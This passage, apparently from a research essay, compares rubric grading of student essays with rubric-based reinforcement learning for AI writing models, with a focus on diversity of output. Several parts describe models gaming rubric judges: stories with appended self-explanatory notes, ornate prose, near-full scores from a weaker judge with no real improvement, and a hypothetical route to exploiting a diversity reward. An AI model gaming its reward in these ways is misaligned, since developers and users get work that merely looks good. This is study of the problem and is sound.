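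Even that result is useful, because the training had no KL penalty to protect variety. But the result covers only variety of expression. The judge looked for differences in language, organization, perspective, tone and imagery, and had instructions not to expect different plots or themes. Six stories about Elias in his lighthouse could therefore count as varied if one was funny and another was written as a letter.

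The paper also prints four complete stories by 14-billion-parameter models, all written in response to a request for a scene from a Roman gladiator's day. The untrained model and the RISE-RL model both chose the title "The Weight of the Gladius", so that similarity, at least, didn't come from rubric training. But both stories from rubric-trained models end with notes explaining how they used the sensory details and political context the prompt had asked for, while the untrained model's story has no such notes. The notes help a judge check the story against the criteria, but they spoil the ending for other readers. Four stories can't show how common this habit is, but Moonshot banned a similar one when it trained Kimi K2.

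There is better evidence that rubric training pushes models toward ornate prose. Hou and colleagues scored stories from all 32 prompts on three faults, with lower scores being better. Ordinary rubric training raised the score for "purple prose" from 7.82 to 8.84 and the score for overwrought writing from 8.38 to 9.71, while the score for being unsurprising or uncreative improved slightly, from 9.19 to 8.84. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) used a different rubric and added a penalty for overwrought language after models optimizing for qualities such as voice and emotional richness kept producing purple prose. A shared style could make stories sound alike even if their plots differ.

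The POLARIS rubric also takes points off for stock phrases and predictable plots. In a blinded test, two readers preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's in 67.5 percent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. This suggests a rubric can discourage writing that seems clichéd. But the judge scores one story at a time, and the study's main results concern quality and length, not variety.

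A researcher could measure rubric training's effect on variety fairly easily by comparing stories from the original model, Qwen3.5-9B, with stories from a version trained on the rubric. Rajendhran and colleagues are publicly releasing such a version. They trained it without the human-written stories that they mixed in as examples when training POLARIS on the rubric.

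## Ways to keep agreement without sameness

A remedy has to keep graders in agreement about a piece of writing without making the pieces more alike. Researchers have mostly studied the scores, so there is far more evidence about agreement than about variety in the writing.

### Comparing essays instead of scoring them

Comparative judgement removes the criteria. A judge reads two essays and says which is better, other judges do the same with other pairs, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a score for each essay. A judge's harshness doesn't affect the scores, because even a harsh judge has to pick one essay as better.

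The usual model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each essay a strength and assumes that

chance that A beats B = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

Suppose essay A beats essay B in six of eight comparisons, B beats essay C in six of nine, and nobody compares A with C. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because 6 / (6 + 2) is three quarters and 2 / (2 + 1) is two thirds. The model predicts that A would beat C six times out of seven. Because it can estimate results for pairs nobody compared, judges need to see only a small fraction of the possible pairs. But it also puts every essay on a single scale, so an essay that divides the judges lands in the middle, just as it would if they averaged their marks.

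Comparative judgement works on a large scale. In *A comparative judgement approach to the large-scale assessment of primary writing* (2020), Wheadon, Barmby and colleagues had teachers judge the writing of 55,599 pupils in England, with a check that stopped teachers from inflating their own pupils' scores. Average reliability ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 across year groups. Tes' *1 in 3 primary statutory writing grades are 'wrong'* (2020) reports a smaller study of 349 pupils in their last year of primary school. Teachers and a senior moderator agreed more closely when they compared pieces of writing than when they used the official method.

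Critics have good reasons to distrust some of the reliability figures. The standard statistic, according to *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, is the share of the variance in the estimated scores that is "true" variance. Some systems choose each new pair adaptively, matching essays that have done about equally well so far. If one of two equally good essays wins its first comparison by luck and the other loses, the system starts pairing them with different essays, and the accidental gap between their scores can last. The scores then spread out more than they should, and the statistic counts the extra spread as true variance. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) says such worries led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and the largest platform, No More Marking, to stop investigating an adaptive scheme. No More Marking's *Reliability* guidance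 now calls the statistic "contentious" and recommends reporting it alongside the correlation between two independent groups of judges.

Adaptive pairing is one problem. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* notes that the statistic may also be too high when judges hold different views of quality, even though a high figure seems to rule out such disagreement.

### What the comparisons cost and reward

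In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher used 150 English essays by 16-year-olds that examiners had already scored in several ways. Adaptive pairing had a reported reliability of 0.97 and random pairing 0.72, yet the scores from random pairing better predicted the students' other English results.

Each comparison took three and a half minutes, and each essay needed 13 or 14. Since one comparison covers two essays, each essay took more than 20 minutes of judges' time, about as long as three examiners would take to mark it. The resulting scores predicted the students' other results only about as well as the average of two examiners' marks. Benton and Gallacher mention a claim that judges can compare such essays in 23 seconds, but at this length that would mean reading nearly 3,000 words a minute. Judges who work that fast would probably have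 to rely on whatever they notice first, such as neatness or length, which students can easily improve.

Benton and Gallacher also tested whether comparing essays itself improves judgment. They converted marks that examiners had given with an ordinary mark scheme into artificial comparisons, in which the essay with the higher mark "won". The artificial comparisons predicted the students' other results about as well as the real ones did. The advantage of comparison over a single mark therefore came from having many judgments and a good statistical model, and a school could have both while keeping its rubric.

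The two methods also gave high scores to much the same writing. Scores from random pairing correlated at 0.80 with the average mark from 17 examiners. Given the 0.72 reliability, the correlation could have reached only about 0.85 even if both methods measured the same thing. Comparison didn't favor long essays any more than marking did. But the judges were experienced markers of this exam, so they may have applied its mark scheme from memory.

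Studies in which judges explained their decisions support the same conclusion. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) describes one in which teachers comparing geography essays used the language of the official mark schemes. In another, by van Daal and colleagues (*Validity of comparative judgement to assess academic writing*), the judges' explanations together covered everything the assessment was meant to measure, plus other relevant qualities, although individual judges covered less. Lesterhuis, van Daal and colleagues found that organization and argumentation informed most teachers' decisions about argumentative essays. These findings are reassuring about validity, but they suggest that a student who has learned to write for a rubric would do well in comparisons too.

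Organizers often remove "misfitting" judges, whose decisions don't match the others'. Critics think this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method trusts experts, according to a post on Loughborough University's blog. A judge who always prefers the strange essay might be careless, or might be the only one who appreciates it.

The best argument that comparative judgement would increase variety is that teachers would have no published list of criteria to drill. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* cites several researchers who think that very detailed mark schemes narrow what teachers and students focus on. But teachers would still see which essays won, and might learn a formula from them, as teachers in Texas did from sample essays. Testing whether variety increases would take the kind of trial proposed earlier, with comparative judgement as an extra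 condition.

### The same model in machine learning

AI developers trained models on comparisons before they turned to rubrics. They commonly fit a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between pairs of answers and use the logarithm of an answer's strength as its reward. Training on such choices doesn't seem to preserve variety. In OLMo 3 Instruct, the training stage that used preference pairs removed 23 percent of the original model's variety.

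The optimal-policy formula helps explain why. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer a thesis-first essay to a story and 40 percent prefer the story. The two rewards then differ by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If a model wrote both forms equally often before training, the formula gives these shares afterward:

| Penalty strength β | Thesis-first essays | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
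| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

When the penalty β is 1, the model's output matches the split among the judges. Developers use much weaker penalties, so a mild majority preference can nearly eliminate a form that two in five judges liked better.

### Asking experts about creativity

Amabile's consensual assessment technique also uses no criteria, but it has experts rate creativity specifically. Experts in a field independently rate a set of poems or collages, each using their own idea of what is creative, and the researcher then checks whether they agree. The experts rate the works relative to one another, not against the best work in the field, so they have a reason to mark down repetition.

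Panels often reach a reliability of about 0.8, which doesn't require much agreement between individual judges. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten judges reach 0.8 if single judges correlate at 0.29, slightly less than Diederich's readers did. The readers of the Korean essays agreed even less about creative content, and it would take 18 such readers to reach 0.8. Because it needs so many judges, the technique suits research better than weekly homework. It is hard to coach students for the judging if they don't know who the judges will be, but if the same panel served every year, its tastes would soon be known.

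An experiment with a language model suggests what could happen if a writer practiced endlessly for one expert. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, which responded to an open-ended prompt by discussing each story's merits and then scoring it. Scores rose by 39 points out of 100. Further training led to mode collapse even without a rubric, so Ye and Benton stopped the run by hand, based on how far the collapse had gone. The experiment used one judge, whereas Amabile would use a panel, and nobody has shown whether a panel would have delayed the collapse.

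### Leaving the top of the rubric open

A teacher can keep the criteria but stop describing excellence. Wilson (2018), in *Write Outside the Boxes*, recommends the single-point rubric, which describes only work that meets the standard. The teacher fills the blank columns for work above and below the standard with comments on the individual essay.

Wilson contrasts this with a typical analytic rubric, which tells students to open with a strong statement, a relevant quotation, a statistic or a question. A student who wants an A has no reason to try a joke or an anecdote. One of Wilson's students was so uneasy with the blank column that she asked for "the other side of the rubric", and she later earned the highest grade on the assignment.

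This is a teacher's account of her own classroom, with no comparison group and no measure of how varied the essays were. The rubric is quick to write, although the comments take time. Students may also still try to guess what the grader wants. Wilson encouraged them to ask her whether their ideas were working, which is good teaching, but an ambitious student could use her answers to work out her own preferences.

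The College Board has tried something similar on a national scale. Since the 2019-20 school year, graders have scored each essay on its Advanced Placement English exams, which high school students can take for college credit, out of 6. One point is for the thesis, four are for evidence and commentary, and one is for "sophistication". Students can earn the last point by exploring tensions in the subject, placing the argument in a broader context, or writing in a consistently vivid style. Few students earn it, and teachers generally consider it the hardest point to get.

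The sophistication point gives students a small incentive to take risks. The exam's three essays together make up 55 percent of the score, so each sophistication point is worth about 3 percent. A student can get five of the six points on every essay without taking any risks.

Even so, test-preparation companies publish advice on earning the point for complexity, such as adding a counterargument or a wider context. The College Board seems to have expected this, because it tells graders in the rubric not to reward a mere phrase or reference, and warns them about sweeping openings such as "Since the beginning of time". Those instructions should stop the crudest tricks, but thousands of students can still add the same competent paragraph of counterargument, and a grader who judges each essay separately could properly give every one of them the point.

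### Changing the criteria during training

Developers can change a model's rubric during training, though doing the same to students would be unfair. *Rubric Dropout* hides some of the criteria at random, while other methods add new ones.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example of how a fixed rubric falls short. A question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers get full marks, although one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an accurate but irrelevant fact about solubility.

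Their method, OnlineRubrics, compares eight pairs of answers to each question, pairing one from the current model with one from an earlier version. A second language model lists the differences that the rubric misses and turns them into criteria, about eight in all after it removes duplicates. Some of these criteria target gaming, such as one that answers should avoid "over-enumeration". The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests.

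| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus a fixed set of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The new criteria raised the win rate by 8.6 points over human-written rubrics alone, but by only 2.4 points after the adjustment for length. On the adjusted measure, a fixed set of general criteria did just as well and needed no extra model calls during training. Updating the criteria had a clearer advantage on some other tests. All the tests measured quality, so the method's effect on variety is unknown.

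*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) updates the rubrics for a model that searches the web and writes reports. At each step, a language model reads the current reports and proposes criteria that reward newly found strengths or penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. Removing these updates lowered the average score by up to two points.

The way DR Tulu chooses which new criteria to keep could be bad for variety. It drops any criterion on which all the answers score the same, and ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores. For a yes-or-no criterion that a share p of the answers meets, the standard deviation is

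√(p(1 − p))

which is highest, at 0.5, when the answers split evenly. If only one answer in 16 meets the criterion, it is 0.24. Suppose half of a model's essays begin with a story and half with a thesis, and someone proposes a criterion that asks for an early thesis. It would go straight to the top of the list. Training would then push the model toward thesis-first essays until nearly all of them complied, at which point the criterion would no longer separate them and the system would discard it. For factual accuracy, this is an efficient way to learn. For matters of taste, it would find the places where good answers differ and remove the differences one at a time. Shao and colleagues' main results don't include a measure of variety that could show whether this happens.

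Rubric updates can also stop working. Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 write rubrics for a weaker judge and revise them as training went on. The rubrics recovered up to 35 percent of the improvement from training on the expert's own scores, using about a fiftieth as many expert judgments. Nearly all of that gain came in the first round. After later revisions, the story-writing model soon got close to full marks from the weaker judge, but the expert rated its stories hardly any higher.

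Another option is to revise the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a bad answer that gets full marks and another to revise the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. Protecting variety would also require a search for good answers that the rubric marks down. If an excellent essay failed because its first paragraph lacked a thesis, that would be a reason to loosen that criterion.

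### Rubrics from several points of view

Diederich's readers fell into five schools of thought, and a rubric by one author may reflect only one of them. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to write criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. Each role contributes three to seven criteria with weights from 1 to 3, and the system pools them.

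One question asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric written from a single point of view rewards an answer for listing all the companies, which isn't feasible, while the pooled rubric rewards admitting this and proposing a narrower scope. Training with pooled rubrics raised a small model's scores by 1.7 points on one test of open-ended tasks and 3.4 on a medical one, compared with the best single-author rubric. The extra computation is modest, with five model calls to write each rubric and up to 35 criteria to check in every answer.

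The five roles are less independent than five people, because one model plays them all and its blind spots may appear in each. Pooling also turns their different tastes into a single target. Suppose two readers score three kinds of story:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Average | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic story | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Tragic story | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
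| Safe story | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A model trained on the readers' average score learns to write the safe story, which is neither reader's favorite. If the reward were the higher of the two scores, the comic and tragic stories would tie for first place, and the optimal-policy formula would keep them in their original proportions. But a model could then succeed by fooling only one reader. A developer could limit this by requiring a minimum score from both.

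### Paying for variety

The most direct approach is to make variety part of the reward. This requires scoring answers as a group, and GRPO already generates a group of answers to each prompt.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's method, DivLM, has a model write ten stories for each prompt. A judge first checks whether each story is complete, follows the prompt and contains no comments about itself. A story that passes at least two of these three quality checks can also earn a diversity reward, the average of four parts. Three of these depend on how evenly the group covers nine genres, three tones and three styles. If all ten stories are somber, each gets 0 for tone, and if the tones split four, three and three, each gets 1. The fourth part rewards names that the other stories don't use. A story whose only name is Elias gets 1 if no other story has an Elias, 0.55 if one other does, and 0.13 if three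 others do.

Before this stage, the researchers trained the model further on fiction, which widened its range but left most of its stories unfinished. The table shows results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Quality (0–1) | Genres per ten stories | Styles per ten stories | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| Diversity reward without the extra fiction | 0.99 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.167 |
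| Extra fiction, with embedding distance as the diversity reward | 0.96 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.230 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.226 |

Human-written stories for the same prompts had a mean distance of 0.297, so DivLM closed a little over half of the gap. Its quality score also rose, mainly because more of the stories had endings. The evidence for DivLM is better than for any of the other remedies, because the researchers measured variety directly and human readers rated its stories as more varied than those of two competing methods.

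The model had trained on genre, tone and style, so its gains on them are like students' gains on a test they have practiced. Embedding distance is a more independent check, but it can mislead as a narrow measure. Rewarding it (third row of the table) raised it slightly more than DivLM did but left the number of styles unchanged.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos anticipated several ways to game the reward. A story can't gain by piling up names, and one with no names gets an average score for that part. Very short or incoherent stories get a penalty. But the reward doesn't measure plot. A model could write ten stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper, give each keeper a different name, vary the genre and tone, and get nearly the full bonus. The quality checks are also basic, and a story can fail one and still get the bonus. Li and colleagues multiply an answer's quality score by how much the answer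 differs from the rest of its group, so a bad answer gains little by being unusual.

A school could copy the idea by giving credit for an argument that nobody else in the class made. This would be unfair to students, though not to a model, because one model writes all ten stories and can learn to make them differ, while a student has no control over the other essays. Two students who independently thought of the same good reason would both lose points, and the safest way to avoid that would be to choose a reason too odd for anyone else to use.
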